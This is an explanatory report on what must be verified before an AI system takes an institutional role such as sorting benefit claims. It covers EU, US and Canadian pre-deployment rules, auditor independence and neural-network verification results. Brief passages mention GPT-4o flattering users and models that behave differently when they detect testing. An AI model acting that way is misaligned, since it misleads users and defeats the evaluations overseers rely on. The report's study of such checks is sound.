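# What must be verified before an AI system is given an institutional role

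## What is an institutional role for an AI system, and what does verifying it mean?

An AI system has an institutional role when it performs a standing function in which its outputs shape infrastructure, public reasoning or collective decisions, and so affect people who did not choose to use it. For example, a tool that helps an agency decide whose unemployment benefit to pay has an institutional role, because claimants bear the consequences of the agency's choice to use it, while a tool that helps one person plan a holiday does not. Regulators have long required evidence before a new drug or aircraft reaches the public, and AI systems now face the same demand. Whether anyone can meet that demand before a system starts work depends on exactly what it requires, but people use words such as "verified" and "tested" loosely.

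### Three kinds of role

A current example from infrastructure is SMART, an AI-assisted planning tool for air traffic management that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched in September 2026. It is part of an $875 million push for more efficient airspace (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). SMART draws on 200 data streams and recommends changes to how the FAA manages airspace and how airlines schedule flights, according to the FAA press release *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. Lawmakers sought a pause in the Washington-area rollout (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*), and there were concerns in Congress about testing and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). By mid-November, the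 tool nonetheless covered all 22 of the centres that handle aircraft between airports. Although SMART only makes recommendations, passengers whose flights move because of a recommendation have no say in it.

Public reasoning is the way people in a society form beliefs and argue about them, and chatbots that answer the public's questions are now part of it. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to its model GPT-4o because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, a 2026 position paper on how institutions should license AI, cites the episode as evidence that sycophancy is also a problem outside the laboratory. This is a borderline case of an institutional role, because users chose the chatbot but the people they go on to advise or vote alongside did not.

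Collective decisions include votes, public consultations and decisions an agency makes on the public's behalf. In one modest example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requested public comments on its draft guide to AI testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and told commenters that its staff may use AI to summarize or analyse their submissions. If a summary omits an unusual objection, the drafters may never see it, and the person who wrote it has no way of knowing. NIST also asked for comments on how to define verification and validation, so the field's vocabulary was still unsettled in autumn 2026.

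Suppose a state agency that pays unemployment benefits receives more claims than its caseworkers can read. It buys a system that runs on a general-purpose language model. The system reads each claim with its supporting documents and either passes it for payment or flags it for a caseworker, in which case the claimant has to wait.

### How such a role differs from private use

The most obvious difference is scale, since one system reads every claim in the state. Claimants also haven't consented to the system, because the agency chose it. Someone who dislikes a writing assistant can cancel the subscription, but a person out of work cannot take a claim to another agency. Few households can switch utilities either. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) describes how the state's utilities use AI for inspections, outages and customer service.

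Correlated errors are less obvious and probably matter more. A hundred caseworkers make different mistakes, but one model tends to repeat the same mistake whenever the same circumstances recur. With 10,000 claims and an error rate of 2 per cent, the agency should expect 200 errors whether or not they are correlated. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation (the usual measure of how far the count varies from its average) is 14. If the errors on any two claims have a correlation of only 0.01, it rises to about 141, because correlation ρ among n claims multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The errors also cluster on particular people, such as everyone whose employer prints payslips in a layout that the model misreads. An appeal that sends the claim back through the same model will repeat the error.

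Because of these differences, how much checking is reasonable depends more on the role than on the technology. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and that only the screening may warrant an independent check. Their criteria include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people it could reach and how vulnerable those people are. They also include contestability, which is an affected person's ability to get reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. Legislators make their own distinctions, with categories such as "high-risk".

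### Verification, validation, evaluation and authorization

Verification starts from a specification, a precise, checkable statement of what the system must or must not do. The benefits agency might specify that the system may flag at most one in every thousand complete claims from eligible people. Verification means establishing that the system has the stated property, using evidence that someone other than the developer can check. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes verification from assessment, which is more open-ended. Finding out what data a developer used to train a model is assessment, while confirming or refuting the claim that the developer used one particular dataset is verification.

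Validation means establishing that the stated property is the one the use requires. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a standard on AI testing, says that verification needs the specification, while validation also needs insight into the user and the setting. The agency's one-in-a-thousand rule, for example, covers only complete claims, and people in the worst trouble may be the most likely to send incomplete ones. The system could be correctly verified against the rule and still be wrong for the job because it delayed most of the claimants the benefit exists to help.

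*The Checking Problem* (2026), which tests models on the office work of regulated firms, reports a case in which an overall score would mislead a buyer. One open-weights model, meaning one whose parameters are public, reached an accuracy of 0.927 across all the workflows but 0.319 on reconciliation, the task of checking whether a financial statement agrees with the records. The model did about as well as chance at judging whether the statement reconciled, and it gave the correct size of the discrepancy far less often. A firm that needed the amount and looked only at the overall score would not have known that the model was unreliable at finding it.

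NIST uses "evaluation" for any documented determination of how far something meets a set of criteria, and treats verification and validation as evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one of several methods for carrying them out. NIST's wording does not specify who must do the checking. This report uses "verification" in a stricter sense, which requires that the evidence be open to outsiders. That sense suits institutional roles better because a claimant has no contract with the vendor and no reason to take its word.

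Authorization differs from all of these because it is a decision. NIST's glossary entry *Authorization* defines it as a senior official's decision to let a system operate and explicitly accept the risk. At the benefits agency, the director signs the authorization. An evaluator's findings inform that decision but are, as Kalkar and colleagues put it, "evidence, not verdicts". A safety case may connect the findings to the decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

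### Where a property belongs

Much confusion comes from checking a property in the wrong place. How accurately an AI system reads figures from a photographed payslip depends largely on the model. Whether it can alter a payment record depends on what the vendor builds around the model, including its instructions, database access and logs. NIST warns that an organization that treats security as a matter of the model alone will get findings that leave out the infrastructure. Even a more capable model would not supply the records needed to retrace what a system did. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them.

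A system's error rate depends on the cases it handles. The vendor may have measured one wrongful flag in a thousand among office workers with one employer each, while the agency serves seasonal workers with five. This difference between test cases and cases in use is called distribution shift. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore limit every finding to the version, setting and population evaluated, and would require a new review when the developer updates the model.

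Other properties belong to the institution, which must give someone the time to read the flagged claims and the authority to overrule the system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two tools in a large public education system, one that estimates children's body measurements from photographs and one that looks for early signs of learning risk in recordings of speech. Both showed technical promise, but neither reached a broad rollout, because approvals, data-sharing rules and arrangements for referring children to qualified staff were not in place.

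Kalkar and colleagues recount that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its algorithmic system, and failed to give the state's auditors the credible, complete and timely data they requested. Overseers can lack even more basic information. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York's regulators opened an audit in September 2026 into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, partly to find out which kinds of AI the companies were running.

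### Three means of checking

*The Open-Box Fallacy* sorts the available checks into formal (proof), empirical (observation of results) and social-normative (institutional review). A proof is decisive, but only within the formal system in which the problem is stated. The agency could prove that the module that calculates payments never returns less than the legal minimum. It could not at present do the same for the language model that reads the claims, because formal verification of large models is generally out of reach, as NIST notes.

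Observation covers trials, field monitoring and ordinary software tests, and it yields probabilities. The agency might run the system on last year's claims and compare its flags with what caseworkers found. This is a behavioural test, or black-box evaluation, because it uses only inputs and outputs. White-box evidence comes from a model's parameters, internal activity or training record. It becomes important if the model shows evaluation awareness, which means that it can tell when it is being tested or tends to act on that knowledge. Its behaviour in tests may then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

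Institutional review deals with rights, responsibility and appeal. *The Open-Box Fallacy* compares it with the way societies license surgeons. Medical boards ask for evidence of competence in a defined role, not a theory of the surgeon's cognition, and the surgeon then works under monitoring, liability and a procedure for withdrawing the licence. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the AI case look somewhat better than it is, because a fault in a model affects every office that runs it, while a surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients.

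### Four senses of "cannot be tested"

When people object that a property of an AI system cannot be tested, they may mean any of four things.

| Sense | What stands in the way | Example from the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No finite set of tests could settle the matter | That no form of words, of any length, will ever get a false claim passed |
| Possible, but needs too many trials | The event is too rare for the time and cases available | An error that strikes one claim in ten million, at an agency with 100,000 claims a year |
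| Observable only after deployment | The system's presence changes how people behave | Whether caseworkers come to trust the flags and stop reading the files |
| Not an empirical question | No result would decide it | Whether software may legitimately take part in deciding who receives public money |

The four problems have different remedies. When verification is impossible in principle, it is usually impossible only by a particular method. Tests cannot cover an infinite number of inputs, for example, but a proof sometimes can. Rare errors call for more test cases, or for a design in which the error does little harm. Caseworkers' habits call for a cautious start and close monitoring. Legitimacy requires a decision by people entitled to make it, so a vendor cannot answer that objection with accuracy figures. NIST acknowledges that testing and evaluation may never fully address some heavily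 debated ethical aims. Any of the four problems can produce an unverifiable condition, which is a condition for acceptable use that no available evidence can establish before deployment.

### The two errors of a gate

Officials deciding whether to authorize an AI system can err by approving a bad one or rejecting a good one. At the benefits agency, both errors leave eligible people without money, either until someone notices the bad system's pattern of mistakes or while they wait for an overworked caseworker. The press is likely to cover only the people harmed by a bad system, which gives officials a reason to fear wrongful approval more than wrongful rejection. If the evidence stays the same, a stricter standard reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful rejections, and only better evidence can reduce both.

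In the simplest model, the agency should admit the system if p, the probability that it is bad, is below R / (A + R), where A is the loss from admitting a bad system and R is the loss from refusing a good one. If A is nine times R, the threshold is 10 per cent. Applying this rule requires an estimate of p, which nobody may be able to make if a condition can't be verified.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* argues that blanket policies allow AI on tasks it does badly and also keep it from tasks it does well, because its ability varies sharply between similar tasks. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution on one complex managerial task. Approving AI for all consulting would have allowed its use on that task, while banning it would have prevented the improvements on the others.

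The gate can also have several stages instead of a single yes or no. Legara and colleagues use four: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, and ready for broader deployment. At the pilot stage, the agency would keep the system to a bounded use, one restricted in task, scale, permissions or duration so that failures are limited and can be undone. It would also set in advance the conditions for revocation, which means withdrawing or narrowing the system's authority. These limits reduce the harm from admitting a bad system, though by less than the agency may think. It can end a three-month pilot in an afternoon, but that does not return a flat to a claimant who lost it while waiting for payment.

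## What do current rules require before deployment, and are they followed?

The European Union, the US federal government and Canada all have rules for AI systems that do work like the benefits agency's. Much of the evidence these rules require shows that someone carried out a procedure, such as writing an impact assessment or appointing a reviewer. Less of it shows that the system has a particular property, such as a low enough rate of wrongful flags. The organisation that makes or uses the system usually judges for itself whether it has met the requirements. A vendor can therefore document its testing carefully and still sell a system that delays too many people.

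### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and places its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, these include AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that older EU legislation covers and requires an outside body to assess, as it does for many medical devices. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) criticise this rule for adopting risk ratings from laws that mostly did not consider the risks AI might add. For example, most custom-made medical devices are exempt from outside assessment, so the AI inside them is not high-risk under the Act even if it performs a safety function.

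The other route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and democratic processes. Public benefits come under essential services. Recital 58 explains that applicants usually depend on these benefits and are in a weak position relative to the authorities. If the benefits agency were in an EU country, its claims system would be on the list.

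The Act's list of high-risk systems covers some institutional roles much better than others. For infrastructure, it includes only safety components, so it doesn't cover a water company's customer-service chatbot. It includes systems intended to influence elections but not chatbots that give the public general advice, and GPT-4o's sycophancy would not have made that model high-risk. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act.

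A provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can also argue that a listed use is not high-risk. Article 6 exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The benefits vendor would struggle to argue that sorting claims is only preparation, since its system passes some claims for payment without a caseworker, and a system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. But the provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must record its reasons and register the system, and the authorities see the reasons only if they ask.

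### What Articles 9 to 15 demand

A high-risk system must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Some of these could produce evidence about how the system behaves, while others mainly produce records.

| Article | What the provider must do | What this could show about the system |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test the system before sale | Whether it meets the thresholds that the provider chose |
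| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, with as few errors as possible | How closely the test cases resemble the people it will handle |
| 11, documentation | Write a technical file before sale | Nothing beyond the results recorded in the file |
| 12, logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Whether an investigator could later retrace what happened |
| 13, information for users | State the tested accuracy and the known limits | A figure that the buyer can try to reproduce |
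| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it and step in | That the controls exist |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach and maintain an appropriate level of each | Its error rate and its resistance to faults and attacks |

VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, gives a stop mechanism as an example of the controls that human oversight requires. Whether a caseworker with many cases waiting would use one depends on the agency.

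The testing requirement comes closest to verification in the sense used here. Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Fixing the threshold in advance stops a vendor from deciding what counts as a pass after seeing the results. But the Act supplies no figures. With 100,000 complete claims a year from eligible people, the agency's one-in-a-thousand rule allows 100 wrongful flags. A vendor that chose one in fifty would allow 2,000 and would still have defined a metric and a threshold. Someone would have to show that one in fifty was inappropriate for a benefits system, and nobody outside the company has to check the threshold before the sale. Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment in the first instance.

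Technical standards were supposed to fill in much of this detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply. But the standards are late, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that problems with them contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules.

### Who carries out the EU assessment

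Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider carries out this assessment itself for every area in Annex III except biometrics. Annex VI of the Act (2024) sets out three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system (its internal rules for developing, testing and correcting products) meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical file to decide whether the AI system complies. Finally, it checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the file.

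No step requires anyone other than the provider to test the system. Market surveillance authorities can later demand the provider's file and penalise the provider if the system doesn't meet the requirements, so some enforcement backs the self-assessment. Until they do, a buyer has the provider's claim and whatever evidence the provider chooses to share.

Biometric systems get more scrutiny if the provider has not fully applied the relevant standards or if none exist. The provider must then involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The notified body examines the technical file and the quality management system, and later returns to check whether the company still follows its own procedures. Jacobs and colleagues regard that return visit as essential for systems that are opaque or keep learning, because a single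 inspection gives little evidence of how such a system will behave a year later. Under Annex VI, the provider assesses itself once and must repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

Products such as medical devices follow the procedures in their own legislation. Jacobs and colleagues found that under these procedures, an assessor could examine the AI system without examining the company behind it. They also warned that the Commission's proposed amendment would in some cases allow an assessor to examine only the company's procedures. The version of Article 43 that the European Union adopted in July 2026 avoided this by requiring an assessment of the quality management system while keeping the provisions on examining the technical file and testing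 the system.

### The deployer's assessment

Article 27 also places a duty on some deployers, the organisations that use a system. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers must assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The benefits agency would have to describe how and how often it would use the system, who would oversee it, which groups of people it would affect and what specific harms they might suffer. It would also have to describe what would happen if things went wrong, including how claimants could complain.

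This could improve the agency's planning a good deal. An official who has to list the affected groups may notice the seasonal workers whom the vendor's tests left out. But the assessment consists of descriptions, and the article sets no level of expected harm at which the agency must not use the system. The agency notifies the market surveillance authority of the results but does not need its approval. Critical infrastructure is exempt, so a city-owned electricity company would not have to write an assessment for an AI safety component in its grid.

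### The new dates

None of these high-risk requirements applied in December 2026. Those for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The *Omnibus* explains in its recitals that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities had together made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

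A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully on the market by then, the provider can keep selling identical units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency could therefore install a claims system in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years before it had to comply. If the vendor replaced the underlying language model in the meantime, the system might well lose this grace period, depending on what counts as a significant change.

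Nobody can yet say whether organisations follow the EU's rules for high-risk systems, but the United States has the beginnings of a compliance record.

### What US federal agencies must do

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced a similar document from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article on both, calls them "intermediate instruments", tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. M-25-21 directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. It binds only federal agencies, so it would not cover the state unemployment agency in the running example, though a federal agency using the same software would have to comply. It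 excludes national security systems, and its minimum practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, access to government services, health, safety and critical infrastructure. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to qualify, including deciding claims for federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, limiting the reach of protected speech, and safety-critical functions of traffic control systems. An official can rebut the presumption in writing. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. For example, SMART, the FAA's air traffic planning tool, only makes recommendations, but they could still be the principal basis for what controllers and airlines do.

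The memorandum requires seven minimum practices for each high-impact use, beginning with testing before deployment. The tests must reflect the outcomes the agency expects in the real world. An agency that cannot see the vendor's code, model or data must test the system another way, such as by sending it queries and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and receiving the results. The first method gives much stronger evidence because agency staff see the outputs themselves, whereas in the second they rely on the vendor to run the test and report it honestly. Either method can produce an error rate, but the memorandum does not set a maximum.

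The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The reviewer's comments must reach that official before the decision. This rule is useful, but the reviewer and the official may well report to the same person.

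The other five practices apply during use as much as before it. The agency must monitor the system for poor performance and unlawful effects, train the staff who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. When appropriate, it must give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. It must also let users and the public submit feedback. Monitoring can reveal properties that earlier tests missed. Training, appeals and feedback may be worth having, but a record that they exist does not show how often the system is wrong.

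An agency that doesn't follow the minimum practices must stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. To grant one, the officer must find in writing that following a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver each year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Limited pilots are exempt from these practices if they meet certain conditions.

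These limits on waivers are sensible, but the officer who grants waivers must also promote AI. The White House wanted these officers "to serve as change agents and AI advocates", according to a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. An officer whose success depends on adoption has a reason to find that an inconvenient practice is an impediment.

### What the agencies had done by April 2026

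Agencies had a year to comply, until 3 April 2026. In the weeks after the deadline, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 of them and compared their answers with their public lists of AI uses. The resulting article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes very uneven progress.

The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact AI uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew four others from deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own list showed that monitoring was still under development and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's list had no information about appeals for either of its remaining high-impact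 uses.

Some agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the minimum practices. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These decisions may be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But it is hard to tell from the new classification whether an agency corrected a mistake or avoided some work.

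The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had published no update and did not respond to the reporters. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations. The department was in a partial government shutdown at the time, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse because the deadline was known well in advance. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said agencies had been working on similar practices since the Biden memorandum of March 2024.

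Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the tool's independent review even though it did not classify the tool as high-impact. Reclassifying a tool seems to have been the easier way to avoid the required practices, since it removes all seven at once, while a waiver must name the practice it removes.

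All this evidence is about procedure, and most of it comes from the agencies themselves. A completed testing field shows that an agency reports having tested a system, not how well the system performed. If an AI tool helped review a patient's colonoscopy, the patient would want to know how many growths the tool had missed in tests, and in which patients. The lists would be more useful to the public if they also gave each test's results.

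### Canada's graded approach

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019, requires a federal department to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it puts a system into production. The answers place the system on one of four levels, based on how severe its effects could be and how easily they could be reversed. The requirements rise with the level. From the second level up, the department must obtain a peer review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The department must also test its data for unintended bias and publish the completed assessment.

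Because there are four levels, a department gains less by slanting its answers than an American agency gains by avoiding its category entirely. Publication also lets outsiders dispute the score. But the department fills in its own questionnaire, and the score measures only how much harm the system could do if it went wrong. The tests and the peer review have to assess how likely that is.

Even willing experts may be unable to check everything that such rules require. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Brown and colleagues (2023) examined how far AI experts could vet a system against two checklists for public-sector AI, one of them drawn from the Canadian directive. They sorted the criteria into those that experts could check with existing methods, those that needed new technical work, and those that technical experts could not settle without help from other disciplines. Fairness,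 for example, needs such help because somebody has to decide what it means in a benefits office before anyone can measure it.

Training data has since become harder to inspect. A department that trained a small model on its own records could examine those records. If it now buys a system built on a general-purpose language model, it usually cannot see the training data and must rely on the kind of outside testing that OMB allows when an agency lacks access. However, agencies can now generate and run far more test cases than they could in 2023.

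### Who checks, and who pays

Replacing self-assessment with outside assessment creates another problem, because assessors get their income from the companies they assess. Under Article 43, a provider that needs a notified body can generally choose which one to use. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the use of private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. An assessor known to be strict may lose customers to one known to be quick. The exception is biometric systems intended for the police and for immigration and asylum authorities, where a public authority takes the notified body's place.

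There is good experimental evidence from environmental auditing that this conflict matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

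The lesson probably applies to AI too, though an AI evaluation is harder to recheck. A second inspector can put a probe into the same chimney, but rechecking an AI evaluation requires access to the same version of the system, with the same settings and comparable cases. A regulator that wanted such rechecks would have to require vendors to preserve all three.

Some proposals would create independent verification organisations, private bodies that evaluate AI systems under government supervision. Hadfield and Clark (2023) set out a related idea in *Regulatory Markets*, in which governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Such bodies could attract experts with salaries that governments can't pay, and could update their tests faster than a legislature updates a law. But companies would still choose and pay their own checkers, so the arrangement works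 only if the government can notice a lax one and is willing to take away its licence. Even a good checker's certificate should not replace the agency director's judgement, because the agency might then stop examining the system itself.

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits will examine the company that makes the model, so the benefits agency would not learn from them how often the finished system, with its own instructions and database, wrongly flags a seasonal worker.

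### Too heavy or too weak?

Critics who find the rules too heavy have some support from legislators. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus say that the original start date risked a significant rise in costs, and the amendment gives smaller companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. OMB's memorandum likewise tells agencies to remove bureaucratic bottlenecks. A long review of a good system also does the same harm as wrongly rejecting it, for as long as the review lasts. Any rule with a single threshold also gives officials a strong reason to argue that a system falls below it. If a modest office tool counts as high-impact, for example, the agency must apply the full list of practices to it.

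The argument that the rules are too weak is based on how much they leave to the people they regulate. An EU provider of a benefits system chooses its own thresholds and assesses its own compliance. In the United States, the agency may rely on a test that the vendor ran, the reviewer is a colleague, and the officer who can waive a practice is supposed to advocate for AI. Several large departments had reported nothing when the best-documented deadline so far passed. For now, this second argument seems stronger where a system makes decisions that people cannot refuse or easily reverse.

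Still, both complaints can be true of the same rule, because paperwork can be expensive and contain little evidence. The benefits agency could draw a random sample of last year's claims, have experienced caseworkers decide the right answer for each, run the system on them and publish the rate of wrongful flags. The state auditor could repeat the test on a fresh sample. Claimants would learn more from those two rates than from most impact assessments, and the testing might well cost less than a full compliance file.

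## Which properties of an AI system can be proved?

A mathematical proof can rule out a particular error for every input in a stated range, whereas testing the system on last year's claims would only give the benefits agency an error rate. Researchers can now produce such proofs for small neural networks, ordinary software and some individual outputs, but not for the overall behaviour of a general-purpose language model. For many of the harms that worry people, nobody knows how to specify what a proof should establish.

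### What a proof needs

Wing (2021), in a review article on trustworthy AI, writes the traditional verification problem as E, M ⊨ P, where M is a mathematical description of the system, E describes what the system may encounter, and P is the property it is specified to have. For a self-driving car, M would describe the car, E would include the roads and pedestrians, and P might be that the car never hits anyone. If E leaves out cyclists, the car could hit one without contradicting the proof.

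Machine learning makes E, the specification of the system's environment, harder to write, because a model has to work on unseen data. Wing proposes stating the assumptions about that data explicitly, but acknowledges that this looks circular, since developers may have used the same assumptions to build the model. One remedy she suggests is to check the assumptions separately with statistical tools. A proof about a learned system therefore usually depends on an empirical claim that could be false.

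The specification can be harder still. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of specifying that a network recognises dogs. Someone would have to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. It is easier to specify that small changes to a picture should not change the answer, or that a network should ignore sensitive features when it assigns credit or jobs. But fairness has many reasonable definitions, and Wing notes that some are incompatible.

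### A worked example

Suppose that a small scoring module takes over once the language model has read a claim. It uses two numbers, x1 for the claimant's past earnings and x2 for current part-time earnings, both on a scale that the agency chose. It computes

s = 2·max(0, x1 − 0.5·x2) − 1

and approves the claim when s is above 0. This is a neural network with one neuron. The max(0, ·) step, which engineers call a ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

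One claimant has x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.4, so s is 0.6. The figures come from photographed payslips, and each could be wrong by up to 0.1. The lowest possible score combines the lowest past earnings, 0.9, with the highest current earnings, 0.5. The expression inside the ReLU is then 0.65 and s is 0.3. The highest possible score combines past earnings of 1.1 with current earnings of 0.3, which makes the expression 0.95 and s 0.9. Every other combination gives a score between these two, which proves that the module approves the claim for any errors of up to 0.1. A thousand tests with random errors would be evidence for this, but not proof.

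If each figure could be wrong by up to 0.3, the worst case would be x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.7, where the score would be −0.3 and the guarantee would fail. For an error of up to e, the lowest score is 0.6 − 3e until the ReLU reaches zero, so the guarantee holds only when e is below 0.2.

The proof shows that the decision is stable, but the decision could still be wrong. If the law actually gave current earnings a weight of 1.5, the correct score for this claimant would be −0.2 and the agency should refuse the claim. The proof would still hold, but it would guarantee a wrong approval, which illustrates the gap between verification and validation. The proof also doesn't help if the payslip reader misplaces a decimal point, because that error is far larger than 0.1. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, ask for properties that matter in the setting where people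 will use the model. For a self-driving car, they consider robustness to changes in the weather more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast.

### How large a network can current tools verify?

The best evidence comes from an annual competition in which researchers run their verification tools on the same networks, with time limits and hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, and the table gives some of them for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

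| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys a stated rule over a range of flight conditions | 139 proved and 47 disproved, out of 186 |
| Power grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | The proposed solution breaks grid constraints by no more than a set tolerance as demand varies | 62 proved and 6 disproved, out of 69 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The answer stays the same across a region containing rewordings of a sentence | 418 proved and 662 disproved, out of 1,080 |
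| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The answer stays the same when each pixel changes very slightly | 123 proved, out of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The answer stays the same when chosen pixels change slightly | 18 proved, out of 18 |

The VGG-16 result is impressive, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, yet the winning tool ran out of time on more than a third of their cases. The tool would do better on ordinary images, because its developers had proposed this benchmark and removed the easiest cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases. That result needs some caution, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition, and this benchmark excludes most cases with known counterexamples, so it might not reveal whether a tool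 reports proofs of false properties.

The sentence classifier is the closest of these to the benefits agency's work. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The proofs cover the small network but not the language model. Many of the counterexamples may also be lists that no real sentence would produce.

The results for language models are much narrower. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) studies a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The paper removes a standard component, replaces some of the others with short programs, and then verifies the small circuit that closes quotation marks. The proof covers 1,280 prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a transformer with a simpler machine that is easier to analyse, but its formal guarantees apply only to a restricted design.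 Neither paper comes close to showing that a current model reads claims correctly.

The tools also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main part of the competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. A property proved by only a narrow margin could therefore fail in use. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

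### Why verification is hard

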